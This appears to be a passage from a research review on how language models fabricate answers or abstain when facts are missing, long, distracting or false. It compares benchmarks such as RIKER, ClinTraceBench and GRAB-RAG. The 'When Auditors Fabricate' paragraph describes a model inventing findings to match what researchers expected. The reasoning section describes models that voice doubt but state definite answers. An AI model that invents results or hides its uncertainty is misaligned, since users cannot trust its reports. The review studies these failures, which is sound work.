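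GLM 4.6 had by far the largest increase in fabrication. At 32,000 tokens it fabricated answers to about 7% of the probe questions, which put it among the best models, but at 200,000 tokens it did so for about 70%. Cut-off replies probably explain little of this, because fewer than 5% of its replies reached the length limit at any temperature. Roig's earlier RIKER study found a similar rise for the model, from 10% to 79%, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one set of documents.

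A model's fabrication rate at one context length does not always predict its rate at a longer one. GLM 4.7 fabricated less at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, but at 200,000 tokens its rate was 47%. A tester who stopped at 128,000 would have concluded that it handled long files well.

Qwen3 Next had the lowest rate of the 11 models at 200,000 tokens, at 10%. Its rate at 32,000 tokens was only 7% in Roig's larger study, where Roig asked many more questions at each length than in the earlier one. The earlier study's rates of 41%, 10% and 15% at the three lengths would suggest that longer files helped, but the larger study does not support this.

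Llama 3.1 8B is a different kind of exception, because its fabrication rate fell from 40% to 32% between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens but its overall accuracy also fell, from 54% to 44%. Two other weak models, Granite 4.0 H Small and Llama 3.2 1B, also fabricated less in the longer files but got worse at finding facts that were there, so the lower fabrication rates aren't an overall improvement. All three models may have replied "unknown" more often to every question, whether or not the file had the answer. Roig's scores can't confirm this because they don't separate false abstentions from wrong answers on the answerable questions.

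### Finding facts and declining to invent them

A model can be very good at finding facts and still invent the ones that are missing. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B answered 91% and 90% of questions about a single document correctly, so a test with only answerable questions would show almost no difference between them. When the fact was missing, GLM 4.5 Air fabricated an answer 3% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 50% of the time. If one question in ten were about a missing fact, GLM 4.5 Air would produce about 0.3 fabrications per 100 questions and Llama 3.1 70B about 5.

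To answer a question about a clause that exists, a model has to find the clause and copy the right number. If the clause does not exist, the model has to detect that nothing in the file matches and write "unknown" instead of a plausible notice period. A model that is good at matching questions to passages may still fail to do this when the best match is the lease for Unit 21.

Roig thinks that resistance to fabrication comes mainly from training, because a model's family predicted it better than its size did. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters fabricated 40%, 50% and 27% of the time, while GLM 4.5 and the much smaller GLM 4.5 Air did so 1% and 3% of the time. The inference is reasonable, but the study did not examine how developers trained the models. Family is also an unreliable guide, since GLM 4.7 fabricated more than twice as often as GLM 4.6 at 32,000 tokens.

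The two abilities can also decline at different speeds as files grow. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy on single-document questions fell from 93% to 82%, while its fabrication rate rose from 12% to 28%. GLM 4.6 got much worse at both. At 200,000 tokens, it found only 58% of the facts that were in the file and fabricated answers to 70% of the questions about facts that were not.

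Length may not be the cause of all this, because RIKER's longer files also contain a larger number of similar documents. A model that gives a similar tenant's rent may be responding to the extra tenants, and an equal number of tokens of unrelated text might have done less harm.

The results at 200,000 tokens also cover only 11 models, two of which are versions of the same Qwen3 model. GLM 4.5, the best at 32,000 tokens, was not among them, so Roig's statement that no model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens does not cover it. The study included no closed models. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, an enterprise AI company with a commercial interest in this subject, but has committed to publishing the documents and raw replies so that others can check the counts.

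### Longer patient records

*ClinTraceBench* (Wang, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) tests closed models on questions about patients' histories. The researchers had a language model turn de-identified hospital records into 385 conversations between a doctor and a patient, each covering several visits. In total, 1,500 questions ask for a test result or medication detail that the conversation never states, such as a patient's potassium level on a particular date. The correct reply to these questions is that there is insufficient information.

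Four models answered these questions with no record, with only the patient's last visit, and with the full record. The table gives the share of questions on which they abstained.

| Model | No record | Last visit only | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.5% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.5% | 89.5% | 69.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 99.4% | 90.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 92.6% | 74.7% |

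Every model abstained most often when given only the last visit and least often when given no record, though GPT-4o mini abstained only slightly more often with the full record than with none. So more text doesn't always lead to more fabrication, since a model with no text may also guess.

Part of the difference in abstention rates between the last visit and the full record comes from the grading. The grading program missed some wordy abstentions, such as "no sodium value was reported on that date", and missed more of them when the model had the full record. A more lenient program raised the average abstention rate from 76% to 84% with the full record but only from 92% to 93% with the last visit, which narrowed the gap from 16 points to 9. The figures for no record are the least reliable because the program also had trouble recognizing refusals that Haiku wrote as ordinary prose.

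The full record was also fairly short. The token totals that Wang and colleagues published imply an average of about 6,000 to 7,000 tokens per question, or roughly ten pages, compared with about 1,000 tokens for the last visit. The results suggest that abstention can become less reliable within ten pages, but they don't show what happens in a 300-page file.

Removing the earlier visits changes the record's content as well as its length. For example, if the question asks for the potassium level on 3 April, the full record might contain potassium levels for 1 April and 6 April and a sodium level for 3 April, any of which the model could mistakenly give as the answer. If only the last visit is kept and it was in November, the record contains nothing from April, so it is obvious that the value is missing. To isolate the effect of length, a tester would have to replace the earlier visits with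 the same amount of unrelated text.

Wang and colleagues argue that the models were mostly inventing details rather than confusing one visit with another. In a sample of replies to the full record, specific invented values made up about 54% of the real errors, and nearly all the others were a bare "yes" or "no". This is some evidence against confusion between visits, but the invented values could include some that the model copied from another date.

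A program that replied "insufficient information" to everything would score 100% on these 1,500 questions, so a high score doesn't show that a model can recognise when information is missing. Given only the last visit, the models correctly answered 12% to 16% of the questions about stated test results, because most of those results were in earlier visits. Given the full record, they correctly answered 78% to 84%, so cutting a patient's record to one visit is not a good way to get more abstentions. Wang and colleagues therefore use the abstention scores only to rank the conditions.

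A better way to shorten the text is to keep the passages that matter. Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues tried this in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) with 100 synthetic patient histories that averaged 35,000 tokens. Of their 1,000 questions, 286 assumed something the history did not support, and the correct response was to reject the assumption or say that the model could not answer. Four small open-weight models received either as much of the full history as fitted or a selection of about 7,000 tokens. Each selection contained the most recent visits, the passages most similar to the question, short facts extracted by another model, or a mix of passages and facts.

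On average, the models handled 15% of the unsupported questions correctly with the full history and 29% to 34% with the selections. Part of this difference comes from Mistral 7B, which failed to produce a valid reply to 82% of all questions with the full history. The researchers counted those failures as wrong. Without Mistral, the averages are 14% with the full history and 21% to 25% with the selections.

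| Model | Unsupported questions: full history | Unsupported questions: mixed selection | Answerable questions: full history | Answerable questions: mixed selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 12% | 31% | 63% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 20% | 57% | 66% |

All three models did better on both kinds of question with the mixed selection, so more caution alone can't explain the improvement. But Qwen3-8B gained little on the unsupported questions, and with only the most recent visits it handled just 9% of them correctly. These are small models, and even the best one in the table got more than two thirds of the unsupported questions wrong. The scores are also approximate, since the two models that graded the replies disagreed on 21% of the replies.

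The selections probably kept some of the most misleading passages, because the test's creators built the unsupported questions around visits that nearly fit, and a search for passages similar to the question would tend to find them. This makes it somewhat more likely that the surrounding text contributed to the errors, but the experiment can't separate the effect of that text's length from the effect of its content.

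### Text that is relevant but insufficient

A model often receives text that is on the right subject but does not answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible, definitive answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because Paris could be in France or in Texas. The definition does not require the answer to be true, so a tester can apply it without an answer key. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one example in its prompt, agreed with human labels of sufficiency on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

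Supplying documents of up to 6,000 tokens made all three leading models in the study abstain less on general-knowledge questions.

| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Much of this decline is desirable, because the documents often contained the answer and the models got more questions right. But when the documents were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, especially when the answer required combining several facts. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text makes a model more confident, but they did not test this directly.

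Answering from insufficient text is not always a failure. The models were right on 35% to 62% of these questions, mainly because they already knew the answer from training. Other right answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, or came when the text supplied the one fact the model lacked. Forcing the model to abstain whenever the text was insufficient would therefore remove many right answers. But a model cannot have learned the notice period of a private lease in training, so if the text doesn't include that clause, a specific answer is at best a guess.

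These results are two years old, and developers have since replaced the models tested. The newer models in *ClinTraceBench* abstained much more often. When a search tool supplied five visits that did not contain the answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained 79% of the time. The two tests' questions differ too much for this comparison to measure progress, but the newer results show that a model can abstain even when it is given related text.

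The form of a request may also encourage a model to invent answers. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) tested whether a model could find odd phrases, such as "dolphin choir", that researchers had planted in documents. Given a large batch, the model returned well-organised findings, but it found only 4 of the 144 planted phrases and invented others. The invented phrases had the same absurd style as the planted ones. In one document, the model reported "disco dance" where the text had "volcano dance". The researchers think the model inferred what kind of answer they expected and produced more of the same. Similarly, an employee who asks for the unusual clause in each of 40 leases could get 40 plausible but invented clauses.

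Even a reply that abstains can contain a fabrication. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about concepts that do not exist. The researchers checked 64 replies in which a model had correctly declined to answer, and 23 of them also made specific claims about related concepts. In 11 of those 23, some of these claims were false. A model might reply that it could not find the lease for Unit 12, then add that the company's other leases all require three months. A tester who labels the whole reply "abstained" would miss the second statement.

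### Does reasoning help?

*AbstentionBench* found in June 2025 that training models to reason step by step made them less likely to abstain when information was missing. The benchmark contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions in 20 collections, including mathematics problems with everything removed except the final question. The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were trained from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. On questions that called for abstention, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average.

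s1.1 answered more of the solvable problems correctly than Qwen 2.5 did, so the training had not simply failed. Letting it reason for longer, up to about 4,000 tokens, raised its accuracy further but either left abstention unchanged or reduced it. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite final answer, sometimes after making up the missing numbers. A user who sees only the final answer would receive a silent error, even though the model had written down a reason to check the answer.

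The researchers suspect the training reward is responsible, since it favours definite answers to problems that have one. In another model they analysed, Tülu 3, abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, which supports this explanation. But the main comparison covers only two pairs of models, and changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

Tests from 2026 mostly show the same pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reasoning models from six families with their ordinary versions and again finds that the reasoning versions are worse at abstaining, relative to how well they answer. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test with 6,069 instructions for robots, GPT-5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning effort. Model size made little difference within the GPT-5.4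 family.

*Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) varied how much Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason about psychiatric cases and found no steady trend in how often it gave a diagnosis when a case had too little information. The rate was 24% without reasoning, 19% with up to 128 tokens of reasoning, and 23% with up to 2,048. At that longest setting, the model also declined to diagnose 71% of the cases that did have enough information.

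Reasoning models therefore still need to be tested for abstention, but these tests did not cover long files. A reasoning model might search a long lease file more thoroughly and correctly report more often that a clause is missing, or it might find a justification for using the clause for Unit 21 instead. A tester should run the files without answers at each length, using the reasoning setting that users will have.

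### Why memory tests say little about abstention

Tests of long-term memory ask questions about long histories, and some of those questions have no answer. LongMemEval, one of the most common, comes in versions of about 115,000 and 1.5 million tokens, but only 30 of its 500 questions test abstention (*DeferMem*, 2026). If a system gets 24 of the 30 right, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 63% to 90%, so a moderate change between the two lengths could easily be chance. The 30 questions also have little effect on the total score, since a system that failed them all could still reach 94%.

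Another common test, LoCoMo, has 446 questions that cannot be answered from the conversation, but some researchers leave them out. *GRAVITY* (2026), which introduces a memory method, excludes all 446, though it reports results on LongMemEval's 30 unanswerable questions separately. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) includes abstention questions with misleading premises, but its two pilot studies report results only for the other questions.

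Some of these exclusions are reasonable, since a pilot study may only need to establish that the evidence is usable. But because of them, a published memory score mostly measures how well a system finds facts. Roig's results showed a wide gap between finding facts and declining to invent them, so such a score predicts fabrication poorly.

### How much longer texts add

In the three tests that compared shorter and longer files or records, models usually handled unanswerable questions worse when they had more text, typically by 4 to 16 points. This agreement is some evidence that the effect is real, because the tests used different documents, models and graders. The effect also remained with a more lenient grader in *ClinTraceBench* and without Mistral's failed runs in the results of Akinrele and colleagues.

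A typical difference is only a rough guide to what a particular model will do. At 32,000 tokens, the fabrication rates of Roig's models already ranged from 1% to 78%, so the choice of model mattered far more than a change of 4 points. At 200,000 tokens, length could matter as much as the choice of model, as it did for GLM 4.6. A company planning to use 200,000-token lease files should therefore remove some notice clauses from files of that size and count the invented answers, instead of relying on a model's score at 32,000. None of the three tests covers the leading models of late 2026, which may fabricate much less or fail only at greater lengths.

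The cause is also unsettled. In all three tests, the longer texts contained more material resembling the missing answer, and no test compared this material with an equal amount of irrelevant padding. If similar passages cause most of the harm, removing the leases for other units would help more than removing the same number of unrelated pages.

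## When distractors or false passages compete with the evidence

A careful reader can rule out a distractor, such as the notice clause for Unit 21, from its wording. A misleading passage, such as an old email that gives Unit 12's notice period as three months, may not look false, so the reader has to check it against the lease or something they already know. Small models often fail to do this, and their stated confidence gives little warning when they fail.

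### Sentences that almost answer the question

Chroma's July 2025 experiment used texts of eight lengths. Each text had one sentence that answered the question and up to four distractors, which the researchers wrote by hand. For the question about a classmate's writing advice, one distractor was about a professor's advice. It had the right topic, the right narrator and the word "best", and differed only in who gave the advice, so a model that picks the sentence most like the question might choose it over the correct one.

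Four distractor sentences barely lengthen a long text, but they reduced accuracy more as the texts grew. A few similar clauses that do little harm in a 20-page file may therefore do much more harm in a 300-page one.

The answer was always in the text in this experiment, so the Claude models' abstentions were false abstentions, but they were also flagged limits. The GPT models tended to give wrong answers confidently. Because the experiment had no matching texts that lacked the answer, we can't tell whether the Claude models were recognising their own failures or were just more cautious than the GPT models.

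Chroma sells retrieval software, which developers use to give a model a few selected passages instead of a whole file, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts do harm.

### A false passage with no true one beside it

Setiawan studied false passages with GRAB-RAG, a test published in August 2026. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds. Half of the 1,000 questions come from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and half from HotpotQA. The test has a matched design, with four versions of the context:

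| Context | The five passages | Response that counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | The passage or passages with the answer, repeated to fill all five places | Answer |
| Degraded | Three places with the answer, two distractors | Answer |
| Missing | Five distractors | Abstain |
| Misleading | One passage edited to support a false answer, four distractors | Abstain |

A program made each misleading passage by replacing the right answer with another of the same kind. For a question about who sang a certain song, it changed Tami Lynn to Anne Archer, and the passage still reads naturally. The misleading condition includes only the 532 questions for which the program found a clean replacement. In a check of 200 edits, 26 made little sense, including one that replaced the Dutch Empire with a brewery. Leaving out the bad edits did not weaken the results.

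Setiawan tested five abstention policies on three small open-weight models, Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The plainest policy told the models to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. Under this policy, they answered at most 1% of the questions when the evidence was missing. When one passage was false, they answered 41.6%, ranging from 14% for Phi on HotpotQA to 74% for Llama on Natural Questions. Of the answers given when one passage was false, 63% repeated the planted falsehood and only 3% were right.

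The instruction tells the model to check whether the context has enough information to answer the question, and a false passage can meet that test. The false statement "Anne Archer sang it" is enough to answer who sang the song. Joren and colleagues' definition also allows a context to be both sufficient and false, so a model that checks only for sufficiency will accept a false email as readily as a lease.

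Asking the models to reason about the sufficiency of the evidence before answering helped little, probably because it made them do the same check at greater length. The table gives averages across the three models and two sets of questions. The false abstention rates cover only questions that a model answered correctly with supportive passages under the plain instruction, so the plain instruction's rate with supportive passages is zero by definition.

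| Policy | Answered with misleading passages | Answered with supportive passages | False abstentions, supportive | False abstentions, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Abstain if information is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% | 8.7% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Compare with an answer from memory | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
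| Check passages against an answer from memory | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

The plain instruction had a cost too. With supportive passages, it turned 378 answers into abstentions, and 46% of those answers had been right.

### What a second pass gains and loses

The last two policies in the table try to detect false passages. The model answers once with the passages and once from memory. If it declines to answer from memory, or reports less than 50% confidence in that answer, the system keeps the decision made with the passages. Otherwise, one policy abstains if the wording of the two answers differs too much. The other abstains if a separate small model judges that any passage contradicts the answer from memory.

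Both policies cut the share of misleading questions that the model answered by about two thirds, but they also discarded many right answers. Suppose one file in 20 has a misleading passage and no true one. Over 100 questions, comparing answers would then prevent one or two wrong answers on those files. On the other files, it would discard about half of the answers the model could have got right. It would also remove some ordinary errors, but few users would accept losing so many right answers in return. Setiawan presents both policies as diagnostic tools and does not recommend using them.

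The weak point is the models' memory. Without documents, they correctly answered only 12% of the questions in the misleading condition. When they did answer from memory, their average stated confidence was about 91%, so the 50% cutoff filtered out almost none of these answers, and the system was often comparing a passage with a confident wrong guess.

To confirm this, Setiawan replaced Llama's memory with the right answer in the contradiction check on Natural Questions. False abstentions with supportive passages fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the share of misleading questions answered stayed at about 7%. With degraded passages, however, false abstentions only fell from 64% to 58%. The small model that judges contradictions may be misclassifying distractors as contradictions, and three notice clauses for other units could easily cause the same error.

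The lease example shows how these policies can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. Without the file, a model may confidently guess three months. If the file contains only the false email, the guess agrees with the email and the wrong answer passes the check. If the file contains the lease, the system discards the correct answer, six months, because it conflicts with the guess.

### Is abstaining the right response?

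There is less reason than the table suggests to count every answer to a misleading passage as a failure. All the prompts that included passages told the models to answer using only those passages. A person given the same instruction, with no other knowledge of the song, would also write "Anne Archer". Since the models could rarely produce the right answer from memory, most of them had little to indicate that the passage was false. The 41.6% therefore partly measures how often the task was impossible, as well as how often the models missed errors they could have caught.

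The figure is still useful to anyone who relies on search results, because they get a wrong answer whatever the reason. About a third of the answers under that instruction also matched neither the planted falsehood nor the truth, which is hard to explain as obedience to a false passage.

The models did better on HotpotQA, abstaining on 82% of its misleading questions across all five policies, compared with 52% on Natural Questions. Setiawan's explanation is that a HotpotQA answer depends on several linked facts, so changing one name can make them inconsistent, and the model may notice. If so, these models can respond to a contradiction visible in the text even though they can't detect a false statement that fits the surrounding text.

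Setiawan concludes that misleading passages also make the models sure of their answers, but the published calibration figures can't establish this. The figures count a correct abstention as a success, so a model that abstains and reports low confidence appears badly calibrated. Under the plain instruction, the calibration error was 0.69 even when evidence was missing and the models hardly ever answered. Stated confidence on wrong answers alone would be a better test of whether false passages remove doubt.

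### True and false passages together

Real files often contain both the lease and the email. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation by giving models the passage with the right answer, either alone or with two added passages of a single kind: irrelevant, on the same topic but without the answer, or false. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the added passages. The models then stated an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%.

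The results below are averages over four question sets, and each range covers three positions for the right passage. Lower ECE and higher AUROC are better. R1-Distill-Llama is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek trained to reason step by step.

| Passages | Llama 3.1 8B: ECE | Llama 3.1 8B: AUROC | R1-Distill-Llama: ECE | R1-Distill-Llama: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right passage alone | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
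| With two irrelevant passages | 0.16 | 0.53–0.56 | 0.12 | 0.60–0.62 |
| With two distractors | 0.14–0.15 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.13–0.14 | 0.59–0.61 |
| With two false passages | 0.45–0.53 | 0.43–0.60 | 0.46–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

Adding irrelevant passages raised average confidence on the two question sets for which it was published, although the passages contained no evidence. The effect on calibration was modest for Llama and very small for R1-Distill-Llama, but both models also became worse at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

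False passages did far more damage. On the same two sets of questions, average confidence was about the same as with the right passage alone, but ECE rose by 0.32 for Llama and 0.35 for R1-Distill-Llama. Accuracy must therefore have fallen by roughly 30 percentage points, and a user who saw only the stated confidence could not have noticed.

Llama did worst on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. With two false passages, its AUROC was between 0.29 and 0.40, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so both false passages had to support it and the true passage was outnumbered. On other questions, the false passages could contradict each other as well as the truth. The model may have followed the majority of passages instead of evaluating their content, but the experiment did not vary the number on each side to test this.

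Liu and colleagues also ran Llama without the right passage. Its AUROC was 0.69 with only distractors and 0.74 with only irrelevant passages, so its confidence was still a fairly useful guide to whether its answers were correct. With only false passages, the AUROC was 0.42 and the ECE 0.78. This fits GRAB-RAG's finding that small models detect missing evidence much more reliably than false evidence.

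The experiment also compared distractors, which were similar passages, with irrelevant ones. Llama's calibration was no worse with distractors, and R1-Distill-Llama's was only slightly worse. This is limited evidence about a 300-page file, because the experiment used three short passages and a model reading a long file also has to find the right clause.

Imperfect search results still improved calibration overall compared with no documents. When Liu and colleagues used ordinary search results, the average ECE was above 0.4 for all four models they tested, which is poor. With the same basic prompt and no documents, it was between 0.54 and 0.68.

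### Training models to discount bad passages

Liu and colleagues propose three rules for how passages should affect a model's answer and confidence:

- If the passages contradict each other, the model should answer from memory, with the confidence it would have had without any passages.
- If some passages are irrelevant, the answer and confidence should be the same as without them.
- If no passage helps, the model should again rely on memory.

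They then fine-tuned each model on about 2,000 examples it had written. For each HotpotQA question, the model produced 16 responses in which it classified every passage, applied the rules, and gave an answer and a confidence. A program discarded responses with wrong classifications and kept the remaining one whose confidence was closest to 100% if its answer was right, or to 0% if its answer was wrong.

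| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.75 | About −5 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.77 | +1.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.68 | +1.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.72 | +1.7 |

The training improved both measures for every model. It also carried over to real search results, where ECE fell by 0.13 to 0.28 with one of the two search methods. But Liu and colleagues cite 0.25 as the point above which calibration is unsatisfactory, and all four models stayed above it in the main test even after training.

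Simply putting the rules in the prompt also lowered every model's ECE, by 0.03 to 0.10, but it reduced AUROC in three of the four models. The prompt seems to have made those three less confident overall without helping them tell which answers were wrong. Training on only the answers and confidence numbers, without the written reasoning, worked less well than the full method and made calibration worse in both R1 models, which suggests that learning to classify the passages matters.

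In one example, a question asks for the home planet of an alien in *The Simpsons*, and three passages give three different planets. The original Llama's response mentioned the conflict but still gave a wrong planet with 80% confidence. The trained version's response pointed out the contradiction and gave 10% confidence. Even if its answer was still wrong, the user would have had a clear warning.

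### Why memory is a poor tie-breaker

The rule that a model should fall back on memory when documents contradict each other is hard to defend as general advice. For Unit 12, the model would be guessing and ignoring plenty of information in the file about which source to trust. A signed lease normally outranks an old email, and a later amendment may outrank the lease.

Models' confidence is also unreliable when they answer from memory, as the confident wrong guesses in GRAB-RAG showed. In Liu and colleagues' own results, every model was less well calibrated without documents than with search results. A model that followed the rule exactly could replace a confident answer from a false passage with an equally confident wrong guess from memory.

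Liu and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, accepting that one of the conflicting passages may be right and that the model's memory may be out of date. They say they are aiming for cautious calibration when a model cannot determine which source is correct, and they argue that the fallback does not hurt accuracy. That holds for three of the four models, but Llama's accuracy fell by about 5 points.

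The training improved calibration on questions with conflicting passages. The model may have learned to report low confidence when sources disagree, as in the *Simpsons* example, which is a simpler explanation than that it recalled more right answers. If so, the useful part of the training was learning to disclose the conflict, which doesn't require the model to ignore the documents.

A better reply attributes each claim to its source:

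| | No email in the file | An old email gives three months |
|---|---|---|
| Lease in the file | "Six months." | "The lease requires six months. An old email says three, but the lease should take precedence." |
| Lease missing | "I could not find the lease for Unit 12." | "An old email says three months, but I could not find the lease to confirm it." |

The reply in the bottom right cell repeats a false claim, but it also shows the employee what to check. GRAB-RAG would count it as a failure if the model recorded its decision as "answer", and a test of stated confidence would record only a number. A tester who uses these four files should therefore record whether the answer is right, whether the reply identifies the source, and whether it mentions the conflict.

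### Hidden signals under false passages

A false passage might leave signs of uncertainty inside a model even when its reply expresses none. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2025) looked for such signs in three open-weight models, Qwen2.5 7B, Fanar1 9B and Gemma 3 12B. GPT-4.1 mini wrote misleading passages for questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered every question 15 times with no passage, 15 with a correct one and 15 with a misleading one.

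The most informative questions are the ones a model mostly got right without a passage and mostly got wrong with a misleading one. On these questions, the measured uncertainty stayed low or fell, even though the model evidently had the right answer in memory and the conflict with the passage should have made it less certain. Gemma's uncertainty values were the lowest and most tightly clustered.

Zhou and colleagues measured uncertainty using the raw scores a language model gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. They treated high scores as strong evidence and therefore as low uncertainty. But adding the same amount to every score lowers the measured uncertainty without changing any probability. Measured uncertainty also fell when the passage was correct, so the measure may mostly reflect whether the text supplies an answer, true or false. If so, the measure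 would be useless for catching false passages, but the drop wouldn't prove that the models had become more certain in every sense.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B had relatively stable uncertainty when a misleading passage turned its answers from right to wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest this means better calibration. Stable uncertainty is better than growing certainty, but it still doesn't flag the error.

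Sampling several answers would probably not help much either. With misleading passages, the share of right answers per question clustered near zero. If the models kept repeating the planted answer, the samples would agree, and Tan and colleagues found that agreement was no better than chance as a signal on repeated errors.

Zhou and colleagues also trained probes on the models' activations, focusing on the tokens where uncertainty was highest or lowest. Their combined probes had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.83 on trivia, mathematics and questions about common misconceptions, and mostly did better than token probabilities. But these questions appear to have had no added passages, so the scores don't show that a probe can detect an answer copied from a false document, which is the case where the other signals fail.

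### Wrong options beside the right one

Some research uses "distractor" to mean a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, and its results can seem to contradict those above. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) asked nine models factual questions from three datasets, first with no options and then with the right answer listed beside three wrong ones. Adding the options raised accuracy and lowered ECE in most cases, and the models almost stopped abstaining.

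A list of options helps the model by including the right answer, so a model that can't recall a name only has to recognise it. A file may not contain the right clause at all. With four options, even a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and a model that eliminates two can guess between the other two. The wrong options also come without any supporting text, whereas the clause for Unit 21 sits in a real lease with a date and a signature.

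Better calibration on a multiple-choice test may not mean that a model judges its own answers better. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence every time. If seeing the answer options raises its accuracy from 40% to 65%, its expected calibration error falls from 0.50 to 0.25, even though its confidence is still the same for right and wrong answers. Once a model stops abstaining, its remaining errors are also more likely to be silent. Multiple-choice scores are therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave when it reads conflicting documents.

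Competing answers can also help check a model's confidence. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* has a model write alternatives to its own answer and rate its confidence in each answer separately, then divides its confidence in the original answer by the total of all the ratings. If a model gives "three months" 90%, "six months" 80% and "one month" 10%, the total is 180%, so its corrected confidence in "three months" is 50%. The correction targets suggestibility, the tendency to agree with whatever claim the prompt contains. The researchers found that this tendency was stronger for claims on which the model was less accurate.

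*CaliDist* (2026) instead deliberately adds distracting text to the prompt, then adjusts the model's stated confidence according to how much the answer and the confidence change. Less stable answers tended to be wrong more often, so instability is a reason to trust an answer less.

Both methods can expose an unstable answer, but an answer copied from a convincing false passage may be quite stable, because the model will find the same support for it each time. A tester should try either method on files that contain a false email before relying on it to protect users from one.

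## When only the length changes

Putting a Shakespeare play before a mathematics problem should not change how a model solves it or how confident the model is. In April 2026, Rodionov and colleagues found that reasoning models check their work less after such padding, and that one of them rates the same reasoning more highly.

### Less checking of the same problems

Five models answered 400 olympiad mathematics problems and 198 graduate-level science questions, each both on its own and after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare under the heading "Old data". The table gives average reasoning tokens and accuracy, first without the padding and then with it.

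| Model | Mathematics: tokens | Mathematics: accuracy | Science: tokens | Science: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 → 16,415 | 74.5% → 67.8% | 12,364 → 6,939 | 85.1% → 82.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 → 6,252 | 72.7% → 67.0% | 3,638 → 2,047 | 84.1% → 82.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 → 11,876 | 73.8% → 64.0% | 10,762 → 3,711 | 78.3% → 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23,090 → 19,879 | 82.8% → 80.3% | 12,927 → 10,922 | 89.6% → 89.6% |
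| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 → 23,380 | 74.8% → 70.8% | 11,121 → 7,619 | 81.6% → 78.0% |

All five models reasoned less with padding, and accuracy fell in nine of the ten comparisons. gpt-oss-120b cut its reasoning the most, by 66% on the science questions. The study's headline figure of 74% comes from another condition, in which the irrelevant text was one earlier problem and the model's answer to it. In that condition, Gemini 3 Flash used 3,334 tokens per science question instead of 12,927. Its accuracy fell by only about one point, so most of the reasoning it skipped was apparently unnecessary.

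The effect grew with the amount of padding. On MATH-500, a set of 500 easier competition problems, a few hundred tokens of padding shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer padding shortened it by about half. The subject of the text mattered little. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and proofs, the reasoning of the two models they tested was only 6% to 7% shorter than with Shakespeare.

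Nearly all of the reasoning lost with padding would have come after the model's first candidate answer. On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B stated its first candidate after 797 tokens without padding and 698 with it, while the reasoning that followed fell from 2,624 tokens to 1,677. In Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, about 97% of the cut came after the first candidate. This matters most on hard problems, where the first candidate is more often wrong. In a separate test of two models, accuracy did fall mainly on the medium and hard problems.

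Padding can also mislead anyone who treats short reasoning as a sign of a right answer. That is normally sensible, since *U-Space* (2026) reports that median reasoning length was 1.3 to 4.8 times as high for wrong answers as for right ones. But Althoubi found that the signal's AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22 on problem sets other than the one used to fit it. If a tester sets a length cutoff on short files and padding then shortens all the reasoning, more wrong answers will pass.

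### The same reasoning, rated in different contexts

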